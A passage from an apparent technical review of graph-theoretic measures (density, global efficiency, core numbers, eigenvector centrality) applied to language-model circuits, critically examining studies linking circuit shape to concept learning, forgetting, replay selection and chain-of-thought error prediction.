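| Mean core number | 0 | 1.83 |

### How the measures limit one another

Anyone who wants useful values for all four measures has to drop directions, and the measures are then far from independent.

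The closest link is between efficiency and density. *Relationships Between Characteristic Path Length, Efficiency, Clustering Coefficients, and Density* (Strang, Cahill and colleagues, 2017) proves that efficiency cannot exceed (1 + D)/2, where D is density. The toy circuit nearly reached this limit. So did the paper's 25 brain scans, each turned into a graph of 92 brain regions. Their average density was 0.483, from which the formula predicts an efficiency of 0.7415, almost exactly the measured average of 0.741.

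A single node with an edge to every other node makes density and global efficiency exactly equivalent, because every pair is then at most two steps apart. In the full graph of GPT-2 small, the input is such a node. Extracted circuits are sparser, so their efficiency can vary more. At a density of 0.05, it can range from 0.05 to 0.525. But sparse graphs can also have short distances. Strang and colleagues prove that the average path length is at least 2 − D, where D is density. The circuits that *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* extracted from the small model Pythia-70m have an average path length of 1.71, and the minimum for their density is 1.70.

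Density and the number of nodes also determine the mean core number to within a factor of two. The mean is at most the average number of neighbours, d = D(N − 1), and at least d/2. To prove the lower limit, we remove nodes one at a time, always choosing one with the fewest remaining neighbours. The number of edges a node still has when it is removed is at most its core number. Each edge is removed exactly once, so the core numbers add up to at least the number of edges, and their mean is at least the number of edges divided by N, which is d/2. A circuit with 100 nodes and 400 edges therefore has a mean core number between 4 and 8, however its edges are arranged.

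The standard deviation of eigenvector centrality depends less on density but strongly on size, because it can't exceed 1/√N. Multiplying it by √N makes the limit 1 for every graph size. The corrected value is 0.24 for the toy circuit and 0.63 for the 100-point star, so the star, which has an obvious hub, ranks first, as it doesn't with the uncorrected values.

Yao and colleagues found that eigenvector centrality correlated less well with learning in LLaMA models than in GPT-2 Large. They attribute this to the uniformly small centrality values in LLaMA circuits, about 0.027 against 0.040 in GPT-2 Large. But the values would be just as small if LLaMA circuits had scores as uneven as GPT-2 Large's and 2.2 times as many nodes. The number of nodes is therefore needed to tell whether LLaMA circuits really lack hubs.

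### Same graph, different computation

Suppose that each head in the toy circuit outputs 1 when it works and 0 when someone removes it, and call the three outputs a, b and c. M could compute AND, which is 1 only if all three inputs are 1, or OR, which is 1 if any of them is:

AND: M = abc

OR: M = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)(1 − c)

With all three heads in place, M is 1 in both cases. If we remove A, M falls to 0 under AND and the output is lost, but M stays at 1 under OR. Both circuits have the same nodes and edges, so they also have the same density, eigenvector centrality, global efficiency and core numbers. The same is true of any other number computed from the nodes and edges alone, so we can't in general use such a number to determine whether a circuit still works after losing a head.

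Trained models seem to contain both kinds of node. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) sorted edges in GPT-2 small circuits into AND, OR and a third type, ADDER, where inputs contribute separately to a sum. They found AND edges by putting a corrupted value into a clean run, and OR edges by putting a clean value into a corrupted run. ADDER edges show up in both. They then removed one or two edges into the same node on the task of naming who receives an object. For AND nodes, removing one edge did about as much damage as removing two. For OR nodes, removing one did little, and for ADDER nodes, removing two did much more than removing one. Removing two edges is the more informative part of this check, because the sorting already relied on the effects of single edges.

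OR nodes in these circuits took almost all their inputs from heads with the same function, while AND nodes usually combined different functions. Only the OR nodes fit the idea that density reflects redundancy.

Adding edge weights doesn't necessarily help. Plain edge attribution patching uses the slope at the clean input, where a, b and c are all 1. There, the slope of M with respect to a is 1 under AND and 0 under OR, so the method misses OR edges, as Chen and colleagues also found. With EAP-IG, if the three heads move together from 0 to 1 across the blends, the slope at a blend t is t² under AND and (1 − t)² under OR. Both average 1/3 over many blends, so the weights are identical as well. With the five blends common in practice, the average is 0.44 under AND and 0.24 under OR, and a cut-off between them would keep the AND edges and drop the OR edges.

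The extraction method can reverse the relationship between density and redundancy. A greedy search, which tests edges one by one and discards those that make no difference, keeps only one edge into an OR node. It would therefore reduce the OR version of the toy circuit to the chain I→A→M→O. This chain has no alternative routes, yet its density is 0.5, higher than the 0.467 of the circuit with all three interchangeable heads. Both have a global efficiency of 0.722.

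Biologists had a similar debate about gene networks. In *Network motifs*, Ingram, Stumpf and Stark (2006) concluded from a simulation of one small wiring pattern that structure does not determine function. Payne and Wagner (2015), in *Function does not follow form in gene regulatory circuits*, examined all 16.8 million three-gene circuits in a model where each gene is either on or off. These circuits have 104 different wirings. Depending on how each gene combines its inputs, every wiring can perform at least 12 functions, and 93 can perform more than 100. In *Control of complex networks requires both structure and dynamics*, Gates (2015) reported that in larger models of this type, methods based on wiring alone misjudged both how many nodes one must control to steer the network and which ones. These networks contain loops and change over time, so the figures don't apply to transformer circuits,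 but the methods fail for the same reason as in the AND and OR example.

### Signs, paths and distances

In an attribution graph, the effect of one node on another along a path is the product of the edge weights, and the total effect is the sum over all paths between them. Suppose the edges from A, B and C to M have weights +4, −4 and +1, and all other edges have weight 1. The total effect of I on O is then 4 − 4 + 1 = 1, but it would be 9 if we used the absolute values of the weights.

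Ameisen and colleagues' influence matrix uses absolute weights, so it assigns 4/9 of M's input to A, 4/9 to B and 1/9 to C. These shares are reasonable for single removals, since M's total input is 1 and would change to −3 without A and to 5 without B. But removing A and B together would leave the total unchanged, although the matrix gives them 8/9 of the influence. The same series with signed weights gives the correct joint effect and is also finite on a circuit. Comparing the two versions would show which strong connections cancel. Eigenvector centrality has no comparable signed version, because the theorem that guarantees positive scores requires nonnegative weights.

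Global efficiency has a different problem, because it depends only on the length of the shortest path between each pair of nodes. In GPT-2 small, a path from input to output can pass through any one of the 12 heads in a layer or none, and then through the MLP block or not. This gives 13 × 2 = 26 choices per layer and, over 12 layers, 26¹² or about 9.5 × 10¹⁶ paths. The shortest is the direct edge from input to output, so efficiency ignores all the others for this pair of nodes.

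Even a very weak edge can be the shortest path. If we add a direct edge from I to O to the toy circuit, the distance between them falls from 3 to 1 and global efficiency rises from 0.722 to 0.767. The increase is the same whether the new edge carries half the signal or a thousandth of it.

Weighted distances are the obvious remedy, but there is more than one way to turn strong effects into short lengths. For example, the length of an edge with weight w can be 1/|w| or −log|w|. Adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying weights, so with −log|w| the shortest path is the one along which the signal is strongest.

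Defining edge length as 1/|w| or as −log|w| can give different shortest paths. Suppose a direct edge has a weight of 0.32 and a route through one other node has two edges of 0.6. With 1/|w|, the direct edge is shorter, at 3.13 against 3.33. With −log|w| (natural logarithms), the two-edge route is shorter, at 1.02 against 1.14, because 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, which is larger than 0.32. If all these weights are positive, the total effect is 0.32 + 0.36 = 0.68, which neither shortest path gives because each includes only one route.

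The logarithm fits the way effects multiply, but it gives a weight above 1 a negative length and a weight of exactly 1 a length of zero. A zero length makes the efficiency infinite, and after rescaling, every node with a single input has an edge of weight 1. If the length is 1/|w| instead, doubling all the scores doubles the efficiency, so researchers would have to normalise the efficiency before comparing circuits. The corresponding entry of the signed influence matrix is a simpler measure of how strongly the input affects the output.

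### Measures as statistical indicators

A defender of these measures can accept all of this and still argue that they can be informative about what a circuit does without determining it. The AND and OR example proves that two circuits with the same graph can behave differently, but not that this is common in trained models. If models that learn a behaviour well usually also develop denser circuits for it, density is a useful indicator despite exceptions.

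Ahnert and Fink (2016) made a reply of this kind in the debate about gene networks. *Form and function in gene regulatory networks* examined the same 104 wirings as Payne and Wagner but studied broader properties of their behaviour, such as how many different lengths of repeating cycle a wiring can produce. The wiring predicted these properties well. A loop of three genes can produce cycles of four different lengths, while three genes connected without a loop always settle into a single steady state.

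This is a fair point about indicators in general, but it does little to support using them on circuits. Much of their predictive power came from whether the wiring contained loops, and transformer circuits have none. Any on–off network without loops settles into one steady state within as many steps as it has nodes, whatever rules the nodes follow, so all circuits would look alike on Ahnert and Fink's measures.

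Better support comes from Yao and colleagues' experiments with the language model GPT-2 Large, where all four measures had rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.45 with how much the model learned about a concept. Because the measures are mathematically linked, these are not four independent findings, but even one correlation of this size would make density a moderately useful indicator of learning. The correlation would not be evidence that the additional edges are redundant, because a circuit full of AND nodes can be just as dense as one full of OR nodes.

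## Correlations between circuit shape and learning during training

The rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.45 in GPT-2 Large come from an experiment in which language models learned facts about fictional concepts and then partly forgot them. Their meaning depends on how the experiment defined learning and forgetting, and on how large each circuit was allowed to be.

### Invented concepts and two stages of training

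Yao and colleagues began with 1,000 real concepts, half of them concrete, such as "dog", and half abstract, such as "love". They took facts about these concepts from ConceptNet, a public database of common-sense relations, and replaced each concept's name with an invented one so that the models could not have seen these facts before. The training set had 3,075 facts of five types, including parts, properties and locations. Each fact appeared in 30 different wordings, and training ran through the whole set ten times. The test covered 500 concepts and 1,586 facts, in wordings not used in training.

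After this first stage, the models trained on biographies of made-up people. The biographies had nothing to do with the concepts, and this second stage made the models forget much of what they had learned. Let L₀, L₁ and L₂ be the logit of the correct answer before training, after the first stage and after the second, each averaged over a concept's facts. The two scores are

learning = L₁ − L₀

forgetting = L₁ − L₂

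Yao and colleagues then computed the rank correlation between each score and each graph measure across the 500 concepts. The results for four models are below, with the correlation for learning before the slash and the correlation for forgetting after it. "Centrality" is the standard deviation of eigenvector centrality within a circuit.

| Model | Density | k-core | Centrality | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
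| GPT-2 Large | 0.447 / 0.459 | 0.447 / 0.459 | 0.440 / 0.446 | 0.409 / 0.432 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 0.399 / 0.411 | 0.375 / 0.381 | 0.163 / 0.175 | 0.332 / 0.372 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.349 / 0.386 | 0.349 / 0.389 | 0.148 / 0.182 | 0.201 / 0.207 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.333 / 0.416 | 0.319 / 0.409 | 0.328 / 0.394 | 0.285 / 0.304 |

Even the weakest of these correlations has a p-value below 0.001, so chance is a very unlikely explanation for any of them. The pattern also held when Yao and colleagues used log probabilities instead of logits, and when they kept 80% of the model's performance instead of 70%. After two more stages of training, one on the concepts and one on the biographies, the highest correlation with learning rose to 0.512. In GPT-2 Large, the average EAP-IG score of a circuit's edges correlated with learning more weakly than any of the four measures did, at 0.268, so the measures contain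 information that the strength of the edges does not.

The correlations are still modest. A rank correlation of 0.447 means density accounts for about a fifth of the variation in how the concepts rank on learning. The correlations also do not show which property of a circuit is responsible.

### Four measures or one

In GPT-2 Large, density and k-core have nearly the same correlation with learning (0.4474 and 0.4468), as expected, because density and the number of nodes fix the mean core number to within a factor of two. The correlations for eigenvector centrality and global efficiency are not clearly different either. With 500 concepts, a correlation of this size has a sampling error of roughly 0.04, which is about the gap between the highest and lowest of the four. At the 80% threshold the order changes, with efficiency rising to 0.466 and centrality falling to 0.324.

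Density and k-core, the measures closest to counting nodes and edges, also have the most consistent correlations with learning across models. Centrality and efficiency depend more on how the edges are arranged, and their correlations with learning drop to 0.15 and 0.20 in LLaMA-3.1-8B. Qwen3-4B is a partial exception, since centrality correlates with learning as strongly as density does in that model.

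Those counts were free to vary, because the 70% threshold fixed each circuit's performance and not its size. Suppose two circuits each have 4,000 edges, one with 400 nodes and the other with 300:

| | 400 nodes | 300 nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Density | 0.050 | 0.089 |
| Range for the mean core number | 10 to 20 | 13.3 to 26.7 |
| Upper limit on the standard deviation of centrality | 0.050 | 0.058 |
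| Upper limit on efficiency | 0.525 | 0.545 |

The circuit with fewer nodes has a higher density and can reach higher values on the other three measures. If well-learned concepts tended to use fewer components, all four measures could correlate positively with learning without any other difference in shape. Density would then rise because the model had concentrated the concept in fewer components, which is the opposite of the redundancy that density is supposed to indicate.

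Adding edges among the same nodes would raise density and usually k-core and efficiency, while the effect on centrality would depend on where the edges went. To tell these cases apart, one would correlate the numbers of nodes and edges with learning, then check whether the four measures still correlate with learning among circuits of equal size, but Yao and colleagues report neither step.

### The random baseline does not match size

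For comparison, they built random graphs by sampling "the same number of edges" at random and computed the same four measures. The correlations with learning were close to zero, at −0.008 for density, −0.046 for k-core, 0.047 for centrality and −0.056 for efficiency.

Density depends only on the numbers of nodes and edges, so random graphs that matched the circuits in both would have reproduced the correlation of 0.447. The correlation for the random graphs was −0.008, so they must have differed from the circuits in number of nodes or edges.

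How they differed is unclear, because the description mentions edges but not nodes. Suppose each random graph had as many edges as the corresponding circuit. A few thousand edges drawn from across the model would touch nearly every component, so the random graphs would all have about the same number of nodes, and their density would rank the concepts by number of edges. A correlation near zero would then mean that the number of edges is unrelated to learning, and the 0.447 would have to come from the number of nodes, as in the example with 400 and 300.

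Alternatively, the baseline may have used the same number of edges for every concept. The random graphs would then differ only by chance, so we would expect no correlation between their differences and learning. The baseline shows that some property of the real circuits is related to learning, but in either case that property could be size.

### Learning and forgetting share a term

In GPT-2 Large, concepts whose circuits have higher core numbers show more forgetting, with a correlation of 0.459. This is the opposite of what we would expect if a high core number made circuits robust, and Yao and colleagues call it surprising. They suggest that dense circuits are more entangled with the model's other knowledge, so new training disturbs them more, and that more modular circuits might hold up better. None of the four measures shows how modular a circuit is, meaning how cleanly it divides into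 separate groups.

There is a duller explanation. Learning is L₁ − L₀ and forgetting is L₁ − L₂, so both scores go up when L₁ does. If the three logits varied independently and by the same amount across concepts, with variance σ², then

covariance of learning and forgetting = σ²

variance of each score = 2σ²

and the correlation between learning and forgetting would be σ²/2σ², or 0.5. Yao and colleagues found that concepts with larger gains also had larger losses and describe this as a trade-off between acquiring knowledge and keeping it. Some correlation of this kind would appear even if no trade-off existed.

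A graph measure that tracks L₁, the strength of the concept after the first stage, will also correlate with both scores. In GPT-2 Large, each measure's two correlations differ by at most 0.024, as we would expect if the measures mainly reflect how strong the concept was before the forgetting began.

Among the fifth of concepts with the highest learning scores, Yao and colleagues found logits of about 18 to 24 after the first stage and losses of about 14 to 26 in the second. A concept that lost 26 must therefore have ended below zero, while one that lost 14 ended at 4 or above, so the losses do not depend on L₁ alone. Yao and colleagues conclude from these wide ranges that the link between learning and forgetting reflects how the model encodes concepts, but the shared term could still contribute a lot to it. A better test would compare concepts with the same L₁, or use the share of its gain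 that each concept lost. A logit that rises from 0 to 20 and falls back to 10 loses half its gain, as does one that rises from 0 to 10 and falls back to 5, but the first has twice the forgetting score.

Researchers have met this problem outside language models. *Sequential Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting in Differentiable Resistor Networks* (2026) trained networks of electrical resistors on one task and then another. For one family of networks, it left out runs that had never learned the first task, because forgetting means little in such cases. It also found that a network can appear to forget less only because it learns the second task less completely. The experiment's designers chose the wiring of each network and kept the average number of neighbours comparable, so a difference in results between two wirings is much better evidence for an effect of shape than it would be in the work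 on concepts.

The concept experiment also uses the same test facts to measure learning and to extract the circuit. The extraction aims for 70% of a logit difference, and both that difference and L₁ include the logit of the correct answer. With only about three facts per concept, one unusually easy wording could shift both the learning score and the circuit. Extracting circuits from one set of wordings and scoring learning on another would remove this link. The type of fact could also affect both the learning score and the circuit, since some types may be easier to learn and also use different circuits. Computing correlations within a single type would test for this.

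### Density can rise while a model forgets

Yao and colleagues also tracked the average of each measure through the second stage. All four rose at first, then gradually fell and levelled off. This shared pattern is further reason to suspect that they reflect a single underlying quantity.

The early rise complicates using density to measure learning, because the circuits for old concepts become denser while the model trains on unrelated biographies. Yao and colleagues suggest that the old circuits temporarily become entangled with new knowledge. The rise could also come from the extraction rule, which requires a circuit to keep 70% of the model's current performance. As the model forgets, that target falls, and different edges may be enough to reach it.

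A circuit can be highly faithful to a model, meaning that it closely reproduces the model's behaviour, even when the model performs badly. In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained Pythia-1.4B, an open language model, on five kinds of mathematical problem. They kept 5% of the edges in the circuit at every checkpoint. Before this training, when the model usually got the answers wrong, the circuits already had a faithfulness of 77.5% for addition and subtraction and over 80% for most of the other tasks.

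Because the share of edges was fixed, this experiment also shows changes unrelated to the number of edges. As accuracy improved, the circuit's edges changed at two to three times the rate of its nodes. The model kept many of the same components but connected them differently. This rewiring changes density only if the number of nodes or edges also changes.

Knowing which edges a circuit contained was also informative in the concept experiment. Yao and colleagues separately trained GPT-2 Large on one type of fact before another and measured how much the earlier type helped. They compared the resulting circuit with the one that formed after training on biographies instead. The fewer edges the two circuits shared, the more the earlier type had helped, with a rank correlation of −0.76 over 20 ordered pairs of types. The pairs reuse the same five types, so they are not independent. Still, the correlation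 is much stronger than any for the four shape measures, and it relies on knowing which edges the circuits share, which a summary of shape leaves out.

### The replay test

The most practical evidence for density comes from an attempt to prevent forgetting. Replay, which mixes some old data into training on new data, helps a model retain what it knew. Yao and colleagues tested whether density could identify the most useful concepts to replay. They trained GPT-2 Large on 7,140 real concepts from AntiLeak, a dataset of recent facts, and then on the biographies. During the second stage, they replayed the concepts with the densest circuits because density had shown the strongest link with forgetting.

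They compared this with choosing concepts at random and with choosing those with the largest gradients, which are the ones whose training samples would still change the model most. Without replay, accuracy on AntiLeak fell to 1.9%. With replay, the accuracy in per cent was:

| Replay ratio | Random | Largest gradients | Highest density |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11.8 | 15.2 | 22.5 |
| 5% | 40.4 | 42.0 | 51.6 |
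| 10% | 60.9 | 59.6 | 69.2 |
| 50% | 82.5 | 81.9 | 86.5 |

Density did best at every ratio, beating the better of the two alternatives by between 4 and about 10 percentage points. The table has one value per condition and no spread over repeated runs, but an advantage at all four ratios is unlikely to be a fluke. Density therefore seems to carry information useful for choosing what to replay.

The test does not show that this information concerns redundancy, or even shape. Yao and colleagues say the gradient method did poorly because it uses its budget on weakly learned facts, which have little to protect. By the same reasoning, a method that picked strongly learned facts should do well. One could rank concepts by L₁, the logit after the first stage, which takes only a forward pass of the model. Yao and colleagues did not try this, or ranking by number of edges or nodes. Extracting the circuits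 took 83 minutes on a single GPU, compared with 11 minutes for the gradients, so there would be little reason to do it if L₁ worked as well as density.

The results at a replay ratio of 1% also fit poorly with the idea that density identifies the concepts at risk of being forgotten. Replaying 1% of the 7,140 concepts, or about 71, can directly protect only around 1% of the test answers, unless those concepts have far more test questions than average. Yet accuracy rose by more than 20 percentage points, so most of the answers saved must have been about concepts that were not replayed. Perhaps the replayed samples helped the model recover the general form of the questions and answers, and samples from well-learned concepts did this better. Measuring accuracy separately for replayed and other concepts would show which of them benefit from selecting samples by density.

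In a further AntiLeak test with multiple-choice questions, accuracy fell from 92.2% after the first stage to 40.0% after the second. Yao and colleagues divided the concepts the model had initially answered correctly into five equal groups by the centrality measure. The share it later got wrong fell steadily from 67.6% in the first group to 50.9% in the fifth.

They do not state whether the first group had the lowest or the highest centrality. If it had the highest, the result agrees with the positive correlation between centrality and forgetting. If it had the lowest, which is the usual order, the model lost fewer correct answers on concepts with high centrality, even though the logits for such concepts fell more in the main experiment. Both could be true if the model had learned these concepts more strongly to begin with. A logit that drops from 20 to 10 falls further than one that drops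 from 8 to 2, but may still be high enough for the model to give the right answer.

### Circuits can shrink while performance stays the same

If circuit size explains the correlations, it would help to know how size normally changes as a model learns. Several studies have found that circuits shrink after the model has learned the behaviour.

Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (a different Yao), followed subject–verb agreement in Pythia-1b and in ten training runs of the smaller Pythia-410m. The models learned agreement within about the first 2% of training. In Pythia-1b, accuracy was 99.0% at step 2,000 and 94.8% at the end. Over the same period the circuit became much smaller. The researchers ranked the neurons at the subject's position and counted how many they needed to account for at least half of the effect on agreement.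 The neurons had to meet this threshold both when their activity was replaced with its average and when it was replaced with activity from a sentence with the opposite grammatical number. The decline was not smooth. In Pythia-1b the count fell from 42 at step 8,000 to 21 at step 18,000, but was back to 41 at step 50,000.

The attention heads changed too. Early on, two heads in layer 15 carried most of the information about number, but by step 18,000 a head in layer 13 had become the most important. In the final model, 18 neurons and this head were enough to account for most of the effect. In two of the smaller models, the circuits grew sharply again when the training loss spiked, so unstable training can also change the size of a circuit.

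*MINAR* (2026) reports a cleaner example from a small network that learned the Bellman–Ford algorithm for finding shortest paths. A sufficient circuit had 73 edges after 1,000 rounds of training and 31 after 2,000, with almost the same loss (0.0578 and 0.0565). The final 10-edge circuit appeared by round 3,000.

Researchers can also shrink a circuit deliberately. In *Circuit Condensation*, Senthil Kumar (2026) repeatedly removed the weakest edges and trained a small add-on so that the model reproduced its original outputs through the remaining edges. Across four behaviours and eight models, the resulting circuits had on average 8.1 times fewer edges than those EAP-IG found in the unmodified models, at comparable accuracy. The method gave a larger circuit than EAP-IG in 2 of the 32 combinations. The same search without weight changes gave larger circuits in 29 of 32 cases, so most of the reduction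 came from changing the model rather than from searching it more thoroughly.

The size of a circuit is therefore a poor measure of how well a model performs a behaviour. The shrinking could still explain the correlations for invented concepts. At the end of the first stage, some concepts may be better learned than others. If the circuits for the best-learned concepts have already contracted into fewer components, they would have fewer nodes and a higher density. This is speculative, but counting the nodes in each of the 500 circuits would test it.

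### Centralisation at a fixed number of edges

*How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?* avoids part of the size problem by keeping the number of edges constant across each model's circuits. It trains four models on facts about invented people, such as where they live and work, and extracts circuits at checkpoints throughout training. Each GPT-2 small circuit has 8,000 of the model's 32,491 edges, and each circuit in Phi-1.5, the largest model, has 50,000 of 886,597.

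The study reports that circuits become more centralised as the model learns, but the term does not refer to eigenvector centrality. It refers to how unevenly the EAP-IG scores are distributed over the edges. If P(e) is the absolute score of edge e divided by the sum of the absolute scores of all edges in the circuit, the entropy of the circuit is

H = −Σ P(e) log P(e)

Entropy is highest when all edges have equal scores and falls when a few edges dominate. In the toy circuit, seven equal edges give an entropy of 1.95 (with natural logarithms). If M→O has half the total score and the other six edges share the rest equally, the entropy is 1.59. Density, eigenvector centrality, global efficiency and core numbers are the same in both cases because they don't depend on the scores. So a fall in entropy is not evidence that a circuit has developed hubs, as measured by eigenvector centrality.

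Entropy fell throughout training in all four models, quickly at first and then more slowly. The study uses the point where the decline slows to divide training into a formation phase, in which the circuit takes shape, and an optimisation phase, in which the structure changes less and the components improve. That point came at epoch 7 of 25 in GPT-2 small, epoch 4 of 15 in GPT-2 Medium, and epoch 1 in the other two models. Such a point alone is weak evidence for two distinct phases, because any quantity that falls quickly and then levels off has one.

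An experiment on the edges themselves gives stronger evidence. The researchers took the circuit's edges from four checkpoints of GPT-2 small (the start of training, just before the bend, just after it, and the end) and used each set as the circuit at all the other checkpoints. They measured how often each circuit ranked the correct answer among its top ten. Circuits with edges from after the bend eventually did 54% better on average than those with edges from before it. All the circuits had the same number of edges, so the difference came from the choice of edges, which changed in an important way around the bend.

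Changes in the circuits' attention heads also provide some evidence of what was forming. During the formation phase in the two GPT-2 models, the circuits gained heads that move information from the person's name to the end of the sentence and lost heads that respond mainly to the words for the relation, such as "lives in the city of". Both changes occurred mostly in the middle and later layers and largely stopped at the bend. Entropy cannot show these changes because it depends only on the scores, not on which edges have them.

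In a final experiment, GPT-2 small was trained on data about a new set of people, and more than 60% of the edges in its circuits changed. Mixing in some of the old data reduced forgetting. This result again concerns which edges the model uses, and the circuits' density could stay the same despite such a change.

*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) also found a fast start followed by slower additions when it tracked the heads that let a model continue a repeated pattern. In OLMo 1B, an open language model, two of the three heads in the final circuit were in place after 0.3% of training. With so few heads, a single head near the cut-off for inclusion can change the circuit's apparent size by a third.

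More capable models can have less concentrated edge scores. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry* (Zhang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) compared models of about 7 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, in which a model trains on its own graded attempts. The scores mostly became more evenly spread. On one dataset, the kurtosis of DeepSeek-Math's edge scores, which is high when a few edges have extreme values, fell from 357 to 223. Models trained on fixed pairs of better and worse answers did not show this change consistently.

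Zhang and colleagues scored all edges between the models' attention and MLP blocks without first extracting a circuit, so their results do not directly contradict the falling entropy inside circuits of fixed size. They interpret the more even scores as a sign of greater redundancy and flexibility, but the edges into an AND node, which needs all its inputs, can also have equal scores.

### Components that spread or gather information

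Rocchetti (2025), in *Modeling Transformers as complex networks to analyze learning dynamics*, followed a graph whose nodes are again model components through 143 checkpoints of Pythia-14M, a very small model with six layers of four heads. Rocchetti set a component's output to zero and compared each later component's output before and after the change. If the similarity between the two outputs fell below a threshold, such as 0.7, Rocchetti drew an edge from the zeroed component to the later one, with a higher weight for a larger change.

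An edge in this graph means that one component affects another, whether or not the effect matters for the answer, so the graph is not a circuit in the sense of the other studies. The task was to continue a passage that mentions the name "Dursley" several times and breaks off after "Durs".

During roughly the first 20,000 steps, the numbers of nodes and edges grew rapidly while the logit of the correct ending rose. The number of nodes then began to fall. Between about 60,000 and 80,000 steps, both numbers declined again and the logit began to rise again, more slowly. Changes in the graph's size therefore accompanied learning in this model, but density fluctuated without a clear trend. If Rocchetti had reported only density, the graph would have seemed to have little to do with learning.

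Rocchetti also looked for components that spread information, meaning those with strong edges to many later components, and for components that gather it from many earlier ones. After about 10,000 steps, the main spreaders were nearly always the token embedding and the first MLP block. The main gatherers kept changing. Heads in the fourth and fifth layers and some MLP blocks were prominent until about step 80,000. Then heads in another layer replaced several of them.

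Position explains part of this difference. The embedding comes before every other component, so it can have more outgoing edges than any of them, and setting it to zero removes the information about which words are in the text. A component in the last layer can hardly be a spreader. But positions don't change during training, and other components were also prominent spreaders early on, so the lasting dominance of the embedding and the first MLP block seems partly learned. Dividing each component's edges by the number it could have would help separate the effect of position from that of learning.

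The shifting gatherers are harder to interpret because, as Rocchetti acknowledges, the analysis uses only one prompt in one model. The prompt is also the opening of the first Harry Potter novel. If the training data contained the book or discussions of it, the model could have completed "Dursley" from memory as well as by copying the name from earlier in the passage, and the balance between memory and copying may have changed during training. Repeating the analysis with invented names would show whether the shifting gatherers belong to the copying mechanism.

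## Using graph measures to predict a model's errors

Some researchers use graph measures to detect a model's mistakes. They build an attribution graph for each step of the model's reasoning, or for each line of code it writes, and turn the graph into a list of numbers. They then train a classifier, a small separate program, to predict from these numbers whether the step or line is right. If the classifier predicts well, the numbers contain information about errors. But a number can help the classifier without measuring what its name suggests. For example, if longer texts contain more mistakes, a measure of information flow could be useful only because it changes with text length.

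### From a reasoning step to a list of numbers

*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether graph measures could predict errors made by Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters. A chain of thought is the working a model writes before its answer. The model solved Boolean expressions such as "(True or False) and True", arithmetic expressions with up to ten operators, and word problems from GSM8K, a standard set of school mathematics questions.

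A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, judged whether each step was correct. For the Boolean and arithmetic problems, a program also checked whether the expression still had the right value after the step, and Zhao and colleagues kept only the steps where both checks agreed. They dropped everything after the first mistake in a chain, because a later step can be a correct calculation that uses a wrong number from an earlier one.

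Each graph explains the model's prediction at the last token of a step. After pruning, Zhao and colleagues compute three groups of numbers:

- Global statistics: the total number of active features, the number of nodes left after pruning, and two measures of the model's confidence in the next token (the probability of the top candidate and the entropy over all of them).
- Node statistics: how active the features are, how much influence they and the error nodes have on the output, and how many features come from each layer.
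- Topology: density, the number and weights of the edges, degree and betweenness centrality, the number of disconnected pieces, and path lengths.

Of the four measures, only density is on this list, so the results provide no direct evidence about eigenvector centrality, global efficiency or k-core.

Degree centrality is a node's number of neighbours divided by N − 1. Its average over a directed graph is twice the density, so these two entries contain the same information. A node's betweenness centrality is the share of shortest paths between two other nodes that pass through it, summed over all pairs of other nodes. In the toy circuit with its directions kept, M scores 4, because I, A, B and C can reach O only through it. Each head scores 2/3, since it lies on a third of the shortest paths from I to M and a third of those from I to O.

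Zhao and colleagues use a weighted version of betweenness. Standard software such as NetworkX treats an edge's weight as its length, so strong effects must first be converted into short distances. Their description does not mention this step. Without it, the "shortest" paths would run along the weakest edges, and nodes with high betweenness would be those that connect others through weak effects.

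### How well the classifier does

The classifier uses gradient boosting, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. Its main score is the AUROC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen wrong step as more likely to be wrong than a randomly chosen correct one. The AUROC is given here in per cent, and guessing would score 50.

| Task | Steps | Wrong steps | Graph classifier | Best alternative |
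|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 126,624 | 0.2% | 75.9 | 58.8 |
| Arithmetic | 155,434 | 1.2% | 92.5 | 76.5 |
| GSM8K | 8,737 | 6.6% | 70.2 | 62.6 |

The alternatives included measures of output confidence and several methods based on the model's internal activity. The best of these on each task was a measure of output confidence.

Even with its arithmetic score, the classifier would raise many false alarms in practice, because mistakes are rare. To catch 95% of the wrong steps, it has to flag 37% of the correct ones. In 10,000 steps containing 120 mistakes, it would catch about 114 of them and raise about 3,660 false alarms. Zhao and colleagues present the method as a scientific instrument and consider it too computationally intensive for routine checking.

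The comparison also favours the graph classifier. Each output measure is a single number and involves no training on the task, while the graph classifier is trained on dozens of numbers, including two measures of confidence. Two of the alternatives were trained probes, simple classifiers that take the model's average activity over a step, but they scored only 53 to 56. On Boolean problems and GSM8K, both probes did best on the token embeddings, before the model had processed them. Zhao and colleagues may therefore have compared their method with unusually weak probes. A better control would be a classifier trained on the confidence measures, the number of tokens and the position of the step.

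### What topology adds

To see which numbers matter, Zhao and colleagues retrained the arithmetic classifier without one group at a time:

| Numbers used | AUROC | Correct steps flagged when catching 95% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| All three groups | 92.5 | 37.1% |
| Without topology | 90.9 | 39.2% |
| Without global statistics | 89.6 | 44.5% |
| Without node statistics | 88.3 | 49.1% |

Topology contributes least to the classifier's performance. Chance could explain part of the 1.6-point loss, because the test data should contain around 370 wrong steps, which puts the sampling error of each AUROC at roughly 0.9 points. Even if the whole loss is real, most of the classifier's success does not depend on density, centrality or path lengths.

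A small loss from removing one group of features can also mean that the groups overlap. If the number of nodes predicts density well, removing density will barely hurt a classifier that still has the node count. Training a classifier on topology alone would show how much information topology contains in total, but Zhao and colleagues report only the results of removing one group at a time, and only for arithmetic. They also don't remove the confidence measures separately from the node counts, so we can't tell which of these makes the global statistics useful.

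### Length as a rival explanation

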